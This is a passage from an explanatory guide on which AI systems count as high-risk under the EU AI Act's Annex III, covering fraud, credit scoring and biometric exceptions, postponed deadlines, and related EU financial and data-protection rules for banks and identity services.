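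Two exceptions remove many of the systems most exposed to attack from Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Point 5(b) covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, such as a lender's credit-scoring model, but excludes those that detect financial fraud, such as a bank's card-fraud model (the list is reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*).

The fraud exception is narrow. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classifies a system that flags possible fraud in applications for public benefits as high-risk, since a flag can delay or stop a payment that someone depends on. The law firm William Fry points out that pricing for life and health insurance has no fraud exception either, unless the fraud detector is a separate system with its own purpose. The Commission says that checking health insurance claims falls outside the insurance category, so the model in the earlier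 example, which an insurer used to decide whether to pay for a cancer treatment, would not be high-risk under that category.

The other exception is for identity checks. Annex III covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. It excludes biometric verification, which Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* defines as an automated one-to-one check of a person's identity. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives unlocking a phone and logging in to a bank account as examples that are not high-risk. A camera that looks for banned visitors at a stadium gate isn't high-risk either if people have to step in front of it. However, a system that searches the stadium's recordings for offenders after an incident is high-risk.

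These categories reflect the harm an AI system could do to people's health, safety or rights, not its exposure to attackers. A lender may refuse someone a mortgage because of a wrong credit score, even if nobody has attacked the model. Criminals may target a face check for new accounts every day, and the system may still fall outside Article 15.

Article 2 excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The cell counter qualifies as long as the biologists use it only for research. A hospital that used a research model to diagnose patients could not rely on this exclusion, because research would no longer be the model's sole purpose.

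The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates will not move if the standards are late again, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

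Systems in use before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore keep using an old credit model without meeting Article 15. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### Other rules for banks and identity services

Banks and identity services have duties under other EU laws even when their models are not high-risk. These laws cover fraud and computer security in general, so they apply whether a criminal uses an adversarial example or a stolen password.

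The strong customer authentication described earlier comes from the second Payment Services Directive. Some exemptions from it depend on the provider's fraud rate, so a bank whose model misses too much fraud may have to check more of its customers. The directive also generally requires the bank to refund payments the customer did not authorise, which gives the bank a direct financial reason to prevent them.

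The Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and many other financial companies since January 2025. It requires them to manage the risks of their computer systems, including systems run by outside suppliers, and to report major incidents. The most important institutions must also hire testers to imitate real attackers. These tests could include attacks on a scoring model or an identity check.

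Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to verify who their new customers are. Companies that issue qualified electronic certificates for digital signatures have a similar duty under the EU's eIDAS Regulation. The General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people and requires security appropriate to the risk. A company that stores face embeddings therefore has to stop impostors from passing its identity check and also protect the embeddings from theft.
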